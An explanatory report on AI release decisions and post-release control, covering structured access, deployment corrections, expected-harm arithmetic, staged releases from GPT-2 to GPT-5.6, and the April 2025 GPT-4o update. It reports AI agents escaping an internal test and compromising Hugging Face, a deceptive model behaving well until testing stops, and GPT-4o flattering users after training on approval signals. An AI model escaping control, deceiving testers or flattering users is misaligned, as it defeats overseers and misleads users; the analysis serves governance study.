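# Release Decisions and Continuing Control of AI Models Served Through an API

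## What release decides, and what a developer can still change afterwards

A developer releases an AI model when it first makes the model available to anyone outside its organisation. Much AI governance treats release as the natural point of control. Developers run safety tests before release and publish the results alongside the model, and several regulatory proposals would require a public authority to approve the most capable models before anyone can buy access to them. The United States already regulates medicines this way, requiring a company to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a new drug.

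Unlike drugs, which leave the factory, most of the leading AI models stay on computers that their developers control. Customers send requests over the internet and get answers back, so the developer can still monitor how they use the model, limit that use, change the model or withdraw it. The release decision may therefore settle much less for AI than for drugs. But it may settle nearly as much if developers notice harm late or respond slowly, or if the harm happens all at once.

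### Models that leave and models that stay

A trained model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. OpenAI's GPT-4 is a served model, meaning that users can reach it only through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's computers. Both were frontier models, among the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

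*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. For control after release, the important distinction is between API and downloadable access, because the developer runs every copy of a model served through an API but doesn't know how many copies of a downloadable model exist.

Downloading a model is easier than running it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) describe release as setting only the initial conditions, after which cost, skill and documentation determine who can use a model in practice. By their estimate, running the largest Llama 3.1 takes at least eight high-end Nvidia processors, which cost about $200,000, not including a server. That price keeps out hobbyists but not a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group, and smaller models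 that imitate a large one's performance can run on a personal computer. Solaiman and colleagues note that monitoring becomes hard or impossible once people run a model on their own hardware.

Release also differs from internal use, the developer's own use of a model, which may begin long before release and may continue even if the model is never released. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, count a company's own staff among the groups whose access needs rules, and criticize research for looking mostly at the public's access. Internal use can harm outsiders without any decision to release a model. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, reports that some 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps, using software tools) escaped from an internal test at OpenAI in July 2026. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure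 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### The case for a release gate

A release gate is a rule that a model must meet certain conditions before release. A developer can adopt one voluntarily. OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that its policy was not to deploy a model it rated a "High" or "Critical" risk unless safeguards lowered the rating to "Medium". A legislature could also impose a release gate, and *Certified Safe* (2024) sketches a possible system of official approval for frontier AI.

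The argument for a gate is close to decisive when a developer plans to publish the weights. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that people who share information cannot later take it back, and that recipients can pass it on to others the sharer would never have chosen. Kembery and colleagues conclude that a bad decision about a public model in one place creates a risk everywhere, indefinitely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a developer's usage policy "a document, not a control" once the weights are public, and adds that volunteers can remove a model's safety training in an afternoon by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. OpenAI made a similar point in 2024, adding that if a future model with open weights posed severe risks, the remaining way to reduce them might be to make the rest of the world better able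 to withstand misuse.

The argument from speed also applies to served models. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. They also give the case of a model that writes out the design of a new pathogen. Once the user has the text, the developer cannot contain the harm by closing the account, even a minute later. Public authorities are slower still. Perez finds that courts and agencies can stop a system once harm has become visible, but are weak against catastrophes that unfold faster than anyone can build a legal record.

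A model is harder to withdraw once other companies depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after 16 hours, when it had begun to produce racist posts, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text that made things up, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues observe that hardly anyone had built anything on either model by then. Shutting down a model that has spent a year inside other companies' products breaks those products, may endanger people where the products do safety-critical work, and sends customers to competitors. The developer knows this when it decides whether a worrying report is serious enough to act on. Before release, it has no such customers to lose, but it may well feel pressure from a rival's launch date. O'Brien and colleagues cite reports of companies that rushed AI products to market.

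Lawyers also like release because it is an event with a date and a responsible party, so a statute can attach duties to it. The AI Now Institute's *What does the FDA do* attributes much of the FDA's power to its control over market entry. The institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) explains that a drug company cannot sell its product until it satisfies the regulator, whereas a large technology firm can simply budget for a fine. According to the institute, controlling market entry also produces knowledge, since medicine learned how many drugs worked only once an agency gave companies a motive to find out. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) applies the same reasoning to large general-purpose models, which it judges may pose risks as great as, or greater than, those of the FDA's highest class of medical devices.

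The law is much less useful once a system is running. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system.

Perez also had two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, separately classify 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and settled their disagreements under rules fixed beforehand. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 of the incidents. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of those, about 80%. In 340 of the 972, somebody could have stopped it and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had put one in place. The legal authority was missing in 506 of these cases and the technology in 126.

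The 80% figure is not a failure rate for developers who serve frontier models, because the database covers driverless cars and courtroom risk scores as well as chatbots, and it records cases where something went wrong. Perez also does not count withdrawing a product after the harm is complete as a stop. The two classifiers agreed on whether a stop was feasible only about 60% of the time. Still, the 340 unused stops are evidence that the ability to intervene does not guarantee intervention.

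### Structured access and the GPT-3 API

The opposing argument starts from the limits of testing before release. O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons to expect tests to miss some dangers. Testing methods are still new. Some dangers appear only when a model interacts with other software, other organisations and people who mean harm, and some take months to develop. A deceptive model might also behave well until testing stops. A model's abilities can grow after release without any change to its weights, as users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to tools. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that monitoring after deployment is necessary, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests retesting deployed models whenever such techniques emerge.

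The Collingridge dilemma is that by the time people can see the effects of a technology, they can no longer undo them. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane presents structured access as a way to ease the dilemma, because a developer that learns of serious harm can still withdraw the model or limit what it does.

Structured access means letting people use a model under controls, without giving them the means to copy or alter it. Shevlane's argument rests on the fact that a model is both information, in the form of a file that people can copy and inspect, and a tool that does work. Ordinary publication releases both, and withholding part of the information is a poor way to control how people use the tool. Microsoft's researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They published the model but withheld the code that makes it produce text. Users could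 get no answers from it unless they found substitute code online, in which case they got the offensive answers too. No partial release could have given them only the inoffensive ones. A developer that keeps the file and gives people access only to the tool can at least try to separate good uses from bad ones.

That takes two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model, for what purposes, and how. Some are built into the software, for instance through the way the developer trained the model, and others are procedures. Suppose a developer does not want its model to diagnose patients. It could try to remove medical writing from the training data, which would be laborious and would make the model less useful for other purposes, or it could vet its customers and turn away those who plan to offer diagnoses.

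Controls on modification and reproduction protect the controls on use. Without them, a user could retrain the model until the restrictions disappeared, or build a copy that never had any. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers prevents most of this, but a user can still collect a model's answers and train another model on them, a practice called distillation. Shevlane suggests limiting the number of queries as one check. Structured access is possible in principle for software on a user's own machine, with encrypted weights or licence keys, but Shevlane thinks this would be difficult and treats the cloud service as the standard form. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2 does not qualify under this definition, because the company handed out copies and varied only their size. Shevlane answers the objection that these controls concentrate power in the developer's hands by proposing that governments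 or independent bodies set the terms of access.

OpenAI supplied the first large example in June 2020, when it offered access to models of the GPT-3 family, then well ahead of earlier language models, through an API without publishing the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations other than big companies could have used the weights, while an API would make them available to smaller businesses. An API would also make it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI said it could not predict how people would use the models, so it felt "inherently safer" to start with narrow access and widen it over time than to publish a model whose availability it could never adjust.

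The first reason on that list was money, and a company that sells access has a financial interest in concluding that selling access is safe. The third reason holds regardless of motive, because it describes a real difference in what the company could do next.

OpenAI was cautious at first. It opened the API as a private beta, a trial for selected customers. Every application had to pass a review before it went live. OpenAI asked how open-ended and risky the product was, who would use it and what its makers planned to do about abuse. The company said it would cut off customers who used the models for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). Shevlane writes that extracting keywords from a passage was generally allowed, spam was forbidden, and writing social media posts was decided case by case.

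The same chapter illustrates how fine-grained the controls could be. A customer wants a chatbot that answers only mathematical questions. The customer's software puts each user's question into a template with a few worked examples, including a political question followed by a polite refusal, and GPT-3 tends to follow their pattern. OpenAI sees every prompt that arrives, so it could notice if the customer dropped the template and began to run a general chatbot. If the customer were running a downloaded model, nobody would be able to notice that change.

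Four years later OpenAI cited a more serious use of that position. Together with Microsoft, it had found and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. The company argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without any contact with OpenAI. That is plainly right, but it doesn't establish how much the hackers lost when OpenAI shut them out.

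### Five deployment corrections

O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sort the options for a developer in this position into five groups. They call these options "deployment corrections", meaning restrictions or changes applied to a model already in use.

A developer can block particular people or groups, or cut off everyone except a list of trusted customers. Either way, it has to know who the users are. Paying customers are fairly easy to identify, but people who reach the model through a customer's product are much harder to identify.

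A developer can limit how much a model is used by capping the number of prompts a user may send in an hour, the number of calls the model may make to other software, or the number of people or applications that may use it. Caps help against harms that grow with volume, such as mass-produced disinformation. They would do little to stop someone from getting a pathogen design, which takes only one answer.

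Restrictions on features are the largest group of controls. The developer can shorten the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, or reset conversations after a set number of exchanges. It can stop customers from fine-tuning the model and limit the model's ability to set itself new tasks. It can also add a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests or answers it flags as dangerous, or retrain the model to refuse dangerous requests. O'Brien and colleagues caution that the usual retraining method, in which people rate the model's answers, steers the model away from dangerous output but leaves the underlying ability in place. A determined user may still find a way to reach it.

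A developer can forbid certain kinds of application, such as any in which a failure could kill someone. A ban in a usage policy works only if the developer also checks what its customers are doing. The developer can also replace a general model with narrower versions for particular jobs, or remove the model's access to web browsing and other tools.

The last resort is shutdown. In its mildest form, the developer takes the current version off the market and may replace it with an earlier one, which is called a rollback. If the earlier version might have the same fault, the developer has to withdraw it too. More severe measures include cutting power to the machines, destroying the model and its data, and refusing to bring it back until independent reviewers agree.

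Developers can combine these, as O'Brien and colleagues illustrate with a hypothetical scenario. After a long quiet period, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send each hour. The higher limit happens to make a certain type of autonomous agent practical for the first time, and such agents spread quickly. Journalists then discover that political operatives are using them to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and raises it again some months later, after identifying the culprits and adding safeguards. The scenario seems realistic in two ways. The trouble began with a change made well after release, so no pre-release test would have covered it, and outsiders were the first to notice the problem.

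Most of their advice concerns preparation. A developer should decide in advance what evidence triggers which correction and who has the authority to order it at any hour. Its contracts should reserve the right to restrict service, and it should agree with customers in sensitive fields on what they will use if that happens. For the fastest failures, it should let software act without waiting for a person, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading. If the threshold for acting is too low, false alarms will cut off paying customers needlessly and lead staff to ignore warnings.

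O'Brien and colleagues note that these restrictions are largely unenforceable for models whose weights have been published. The restrictions are equally ineffective against a thief who has copied the weights from the developer's servers.

### Comparing the expected harm

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans uses a formal model to answer how fast a society should adopt AI when it does not know whether AI is harmful. This question is related to how much the power to correct is worth. The model has two periods. Let B be the benefit of full adoption in one period, D the damage if the technology proves harmful (with D larger than B), m the probability that it is harmful, and r the weight that the planner gives to the second period. Full adoption in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful.

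If adoption is reversible, a planner who adopts fully expects B − mD in the first period. In the second the planner carries on only if no damage has appeared, which is worth r(1 − m)B. The sum is positive when

m < (1 + r)B / (D + rB).

(The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in that denominator, but the payoff it starts from gives a plus.) If adoption is irreversible, the planner who finds damage has to live with it for a second period, and full adoption at the outset is best only when

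m ≤ B / (D + r(D − B)).

With the invented values B = 1, D = 4 and r = 0.9, the planner who can reverse should adopt in full as long as the chance of harm is below about 39%. The planner who cannot reverse should adopt in full only up to about 15%, and above that should hold back some or all of the adoption. A planner who cared only about the first period would stop at 25%. The ability to undo a decision therefore justifies much bolder adoption, even a first step with an expected loss, because the planner learns from it.

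Gans assumes that harms can be discovered only through real use. Acemoglu and Lensman, in the earlier paper Gans is answering, assume that knowledge arrives with time whether or not anyone adopts the technology, as it would from laboratory work. Under that assumption, waiting is the better policy. Each assumption is surely true of some harms. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model explains how to make a nerve agent, but it is harder for them to find out there how a million lonely people will use a flattering chatbot.

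Gans's planner also reverses course completely, at the end of the very first period. Real corrections come late and remove only part of the harm. A simpler sum allows for that. Let p be the chance that a model proves harmful, h the harm it does per month, and T the number of months that the harm would last if nobody intervened. Let d be the detection time, from the start of the harm to the developer's noticing it, and c the correction time, from noticing to the moment a correction takes effect. Let e be the correction effect, the share of the continuing harm that the correction removes. If release is final, as with published weights, the expected harm is

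p · h · T.

If the developer serves the model, the harm runs at full strength for d + c months and at a fraction 1 − e of its strength for the rest:

p · h · [(d + c) + (1 − e)(T − d − c)].

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing harm (p = 0.1), and that the harm would be 10 units a month (h = 10) for 24 months. The expected harm from final release is then 0.1 × 10 × 24 = 24 units. Now suppose the model is served, and its developer takes two months to notice the harm and one to make a correction that removes 80% of it. The expected harm is then 0.1 × 10 × (3 + 0.2 × 21) = 7.2 units, less than a third of the harm expected from final release.

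If the developer instead takes a year to notice, with everything else unchanged, the bracket becomes 13 + 0.2 × 11, and the expected harm rises to 15.2. This removes nearly half of the advantage over final release, even though the developer has the same powers as before and uses them just as well once it notices.

| Invented case (p = 0.1, h = 10, T = 24, c = 1) | d (months) | e | Expected harm |
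|---|---|---|---|
| Release is final | – | – | 24 |
| Served, quick detection, strong correction | 2 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Served, slow detection, strong correction | 12 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| Served, quick detection, weak correction | 2 | 0.2 | 19.8 |
| Served, slow detection, complete correction | 12 | 1 | 13 |

In the last two rows, a developer that reacts within three months but removes only a fifth of the harm does worse than one that does nothing for a year and then fixes the problem entirely. Companies like to report how fast they responded to an incident. The correction effect is harder to measure, and outsiders seldom have the data.

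The calculation's omissions mostly favor the served model. Using the same value of p in both cases favors open weights, since their users can remove the safeguards. But the calculation ignores the damage a correction does to customers who relied on the model, and it counts a harm as gone when it may only have moved elsewhere. For example, if a spammer loses an account and carries on with a downloaded model, the developer records less harm even though the total hasn't fallen. O'Brien and colleagues worry that open models will soon match whatever ability a developer has withdrawn.

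The calculation also assumes that harm accumulates month by month. If the same 240 units (10 a month for 24 months) instead occur all at once, before d + c has passed, expected harm is 0.1 × 240 = 24 units whether the weights are public or the developer serves the model. The correction comes too late to prevent any of it, so e drops out of the calculation. Only something that acts earlier can lower the figure, such as an automatic filter that cuts d + c to seconds or a test that keeps the model from being released. A test that caught half of all dangerous models before release would cut expected harm to 12 units in both cases, so for this kind of catastrophe the release decision matters just as much when the developer keeps the weights.

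## Staged release, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.6

In a staged release, a developer starts with a smaller model, fewer users or fewer features, looks for problems, and then decides whether to go further. A fault that testing missed then reaches a few people before it reaches everyone. Whether the developer can also reverse a step depends on what the early users received. In 2019, OpenAI staged GPT-2 by publishing increasingly large versions for anyone to download. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI staged two much stronger models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol, by limiting who could send requests to them.

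### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model, trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, could continue a prompt in a matching style for a page or more. Getting a good sample took a few tries, and the model sometimes described fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it still feared people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, flood social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. It therefore published only a small version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

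Three larger versions followed. Synced (2019) dates the last of them to 5 November.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters (number of weights) | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

OpenAI used size as a rough measure of danger. In May it judged that the second version carried a higher risk of misuse than the first but a much lower risk than the full model. It also considered how much human work each version needed to produce coherent text, what uses it could see or infer, and how soon other groups would publish something similar. OpenAI hoped the delay would limit how many groups reproduced the model at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish, but it never expected to keep the technology away from capable researchers. By August it had spoken with more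 than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version five times the size of OpenAI's largest.

Between stages, four research partners studied the full model. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles written by GPT-2, and 72% of one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would. In a later Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of text from the three larger versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI took the small gap between the last two scores as a reason to publish the full model.

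That was the right comparison for OpenAI's decision in November, since the 774-million-parameter version was already public. But it is risky to use across a long series of stages, because each step can look small compared with the last, and together they can add up to a release that nobody would have approved in February.

The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 to write white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist propaganda. This was direct evidence that misuse was possible, and it was available before the last stage of the release, but OpenAI still went ahead with that stage. The University of Oregon tested the model for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could recognise text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2.

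OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. On a platform with a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that judged 95% of both kinds correctly would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. More than four in five of its flags would be false. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only 990 human posts.

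OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse of GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes how its authors monitored forums and chat groups where people discuss misinformation, malware and fraud. They found plenty of talk about misusing GPT-2 after its first release, which rose and fell with press coverage, but few experiments and no successful misuse. Because state-backed groups rarely discuss their work in the open, the authors also asked professional threat analysts about them. The analysts had noticed no change either.

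This is only weak evidence that staging worked. GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to help a spammer, in which case publishing the full model in February would have done no harm. OpenAI also had no record of what people did with their downloaded copies and conceded that it could not know of every threat.

OpenAI also could not have reversed a stage. In August it said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its plan to publish the full model, but it could not have recalled the versions that people had already downloaded. In the formula for expected harm given earlier, staging kept h, the harm per month, low for a while, but left e, the share of harm that a correction removes, at zero.

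By November other groups had released larger models, so holding back the full GPT-2 would have protected little. OpenAI published it partly to give the field one full example of a staged release.

The decision to withhold the model had divided researchers from the start. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended it against the objection that Photoshop also lets anyone fake media. The essay replied that faking media had never been so easy and that the public had never depended so much on social media for its facts. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published on fast.ai the day after the announcement, made a case for release. The post left the right answer open, but said that the case for publishing had received little serious thought and called for people from several fields to judge such questions together. According to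 MIT Technology Review, OpenAI's report on the process concluded that both the staged release and the research partnerships were worth repeating.

### Solaiman's gradient, and access in practice

Solaiman proposed a six-level gradient of release in 2023. GPT-2 started at the second level, gradual or staged release, and ended up as a downloadable model. Models nearer the open end are easier for outsiders to audit and harder for anyone to control. Near the closed end, only the developer can study a model properly, and a few rich companies decide what it does and whom it serves.

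Solaiman treats gating, the selection of users, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with a hosted app, an API or a download. A gate on downloads is much less reliable than one on a hosted model, because researchers share files and passwords with colleagues. In 2022 Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. By contrast, OpenAI, which had shared GPT-2 with partners, reported in August 2019 that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model.

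Developers of large models moved away from offering them for download after GPT-2. In Solaiman's survey of releases from 2018 to 2022, most language models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were relatively open, while large companies tended to keep their most powerful models closed.

Who can use a model in practice depends on more than its level on the gradient, so Solaiman and colleagues also look at three axes. Resourcing covers the hardware and money that a user needs. Technical usability covers skill, interfaces and eligibility rules, such as limits by age or country. Utility is whether the model does anything useful for the person, for instance in their language. A change on any axis can widen access without a new release. In May 2019, for example, Adam King launched TalktoTransformer.com, where anyone could type a prompt and read GPT-2's continuation. The model was already public,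 but the site let people who had never run a program use it, without any decision by OpenAI.

The developer of a served model controls more of these axes, including the price and which customers are eligible. Solaiman and colleagues warn that choosing the right users takes real investigation, and that a developer that picks them by field of expertise may miss unforeseen contributions. They also note that misuse is harder to manage with more users, which is an argument for starting with few.

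### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to offer the model to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. In a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. Maintainers had patched the flaws in both systems before Anthropic described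 them.

Anthropic chose who could use the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, which started with eleven partners, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model for defensive work, such as scanning their own code and testing their own systems, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Those credits matter on the resourcing axis because the model afterwards cost $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens.

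Anthropic relied on careful selection of users in place of a safeguard it did not yet have. It said it needed better ways to detect and block the most dangerous output from models of this class before it could offer them widely. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous model in its Claude Opus line. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card describing the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published a model card without putting the model on the market.

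Anthropic widened access on 2 June, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states the criterion more exactly than the April announcement did, as whether a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most of the partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and every member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

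In the same post, Anthropic wrote that safeguards good enough for general release did not exist yet, at Anthropic or, as far as it knew, anywhere else. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, which offered Mythos-level abilities to the public behind filters that blocked certain questions about cybersecurity and biology. Blocking a range of questions is presumably easier than telling a defender's question from an attacker's, which may explain why the release came so soon. Three days after the release, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview.

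In October, Anthropic replaced its list of invited partners with an application process that offers security teams three tiers of access. A similar programme serves biologists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the arrangement for the latest version, which uses the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 but has fewer restrictions. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse. The price has fallen to $8 and $40 per million tokens.

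OpenAI released each stage of GPT-2 as a separate file, which users could keep once they had it. Anthropic now offers one model at several stages of release at once, and can move a customer between stages or end their access. But as with the pathogen design described earlier, closing an account does not take back an exploit that the customer has already copied.

### Thirteen days of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 in late June 2026 in three versions: Sol, the strongest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its release. OpenAI had been showing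 the model to officials for a month and expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had not expected the government to approve each customer.

The limited release began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave feedback. OpenAI did not identify the companies, and the government published no criteria for approving them. Outsiders therefore cannot compare OpenAI's first customers with a stated purpose, as they can with Anthropic's partners.

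Far more is public about the technical safeguards. OpenAI rated all three versions "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, one step below its top rating. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes several layers of protection. OpenAI trained the models to refuse forbidden requests, and classifiers check answers as the model writes them. In riskier cases, the classifiers can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the whole conversation and either releases or withholds the answer. OpenAI may also review the other conversations of an account with flagged activity, which helps distinguish a persistent attacker from a security researcher whose questions look similar.

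OpenAI had used over 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attempts to break these protections, and people kept trying during the preview. OpenAI also wanted to learn how often the filters interfered with legitimate work. A stage of real use can provide this kind of information, which laboratory tests usually can't, although 20 hand-picked companies are unlikely to behave like the public.

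The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the models further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced a general launch for 9 July. The restricted stage lasted 13 days, compared with almost nine months for GPT-2. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. Thirteen days may have been long enough to fix some faults in the filters, but it was hardly long enough to learn how criminals would adapt to them.

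A model served through an API can have a shorter stage of limited access, because its developer can still control it afterwards. OpenAI kept most of its controls over GPT-5.6 after 9 July. It said in the system card for the general release that it would continuously run automated attacks on its own safeguards, and would reproduce and fix reported weaknesses. It could also have limited access to fewer users again, which was never possible with GPT-2.

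### Who gets in first

The best argument for limiting a model to chosen customers is that it gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get the same tool. Anthropic wrote in June that Glasswing's partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching them. A flaw remains dangerous until someone has written a fix and users have installed it. Restricting access gives defenders time for this work only while no rival offers an equally capable model without such limits. Anthropic expected many other companies to reach that level within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months after Glasswing began, OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploit-writing.

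The argument fits Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.6. Twenty companies could not repair much of the world's software in GPT-5.6's 13-day stage, but the stage could give the government time to test the model and OpenAI time to adjust its filters.

OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion about what would help defenders. It said the government's process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who need them, including network defenders. In its system card, it argued that broad access would itself make people safer, since GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to prefer this view, but Anthropic agrees with part of it, having estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need the strongest tools. The main disagreement is over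 whether filters can hold back attackers well enough in the meantime. If they can, limiting the model to a few customers mostly delays repairs. Otherwise, opening it to everyone also helps attackers, who may need only one unpatched flaw.

Selection also favours insiders. Glasswing's partners could repair their own products and learn to work with the model before competitors had access to it. They included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose rivals outside the programme had to wait. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were partners and also sold access to the model through their cloud services. This doesn't show that Anthropic chose badly, because companies with widely used software are the natural place to start. But it is an example of the concentration of power that Solaiman described, and adding water companies and hospitals in June only partly corrected it.

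When the government approves which customers get a model, critics object on legal grounds. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress and co-author of a bipartisan AI bill, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest model. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the same administration, called the result an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. Other critics told Roytburg and Nolan that without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour some companies and leave the others with no legal remedy.

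In a statement to Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) on the July launch, a White House official said that the government neither requires nor grants permission to release models, and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release them. The official cited President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which bars mandatory federal licensing of AI models. That may be formally correct, but two weeks before OpenAI accepted the limit, the Commerce Department had effectively forced Anthropic's newest models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to doubt that a request was optional. The White House's position also makes Trahan's complaint harder to answer, because a company left off the list has no decision to challenge if officials never made one.

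Anthropic's choices were no easier to appeal, though a rejected applicant could look for another supplier. In April, the company suggested that an independent body bringing together private and public organisations might eventually take over large security projects of this kind. No such body chose the first 20 customers to receive GPT-5.6.

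## Changing a live model: GPT-4o and Grok

Developers keep changing a model after its general launch. They retrain it, rewrite its instructions and add features, usually under the same name, and any of these changes can introduce a fault that the original tests could not have found. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and the company reversed it within five days. xAI was much slower to respond the following winter, when people used its chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs.

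### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes these updates. Staff fine-tune a base model on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

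The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. The updated model flattered users, and its answers could also confirm their doubts, feed their anger or encourage them to act on impulse.

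Before launch, the model generally did well on automated tests of its behaviour and of skills such as mathematics and coding. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version while the rest kept the old one, and the group seemed to like it. The model passed the safety tests that could block a launch, but these dealt mostly with malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed it as a risk of GPT-4o for some time.

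OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, in sessions it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model felt slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good test results and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

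The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' immediate approval, and the test partly measured the same thing, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well in both. The testers' unease was vague, but they were judging the model by a different standard.

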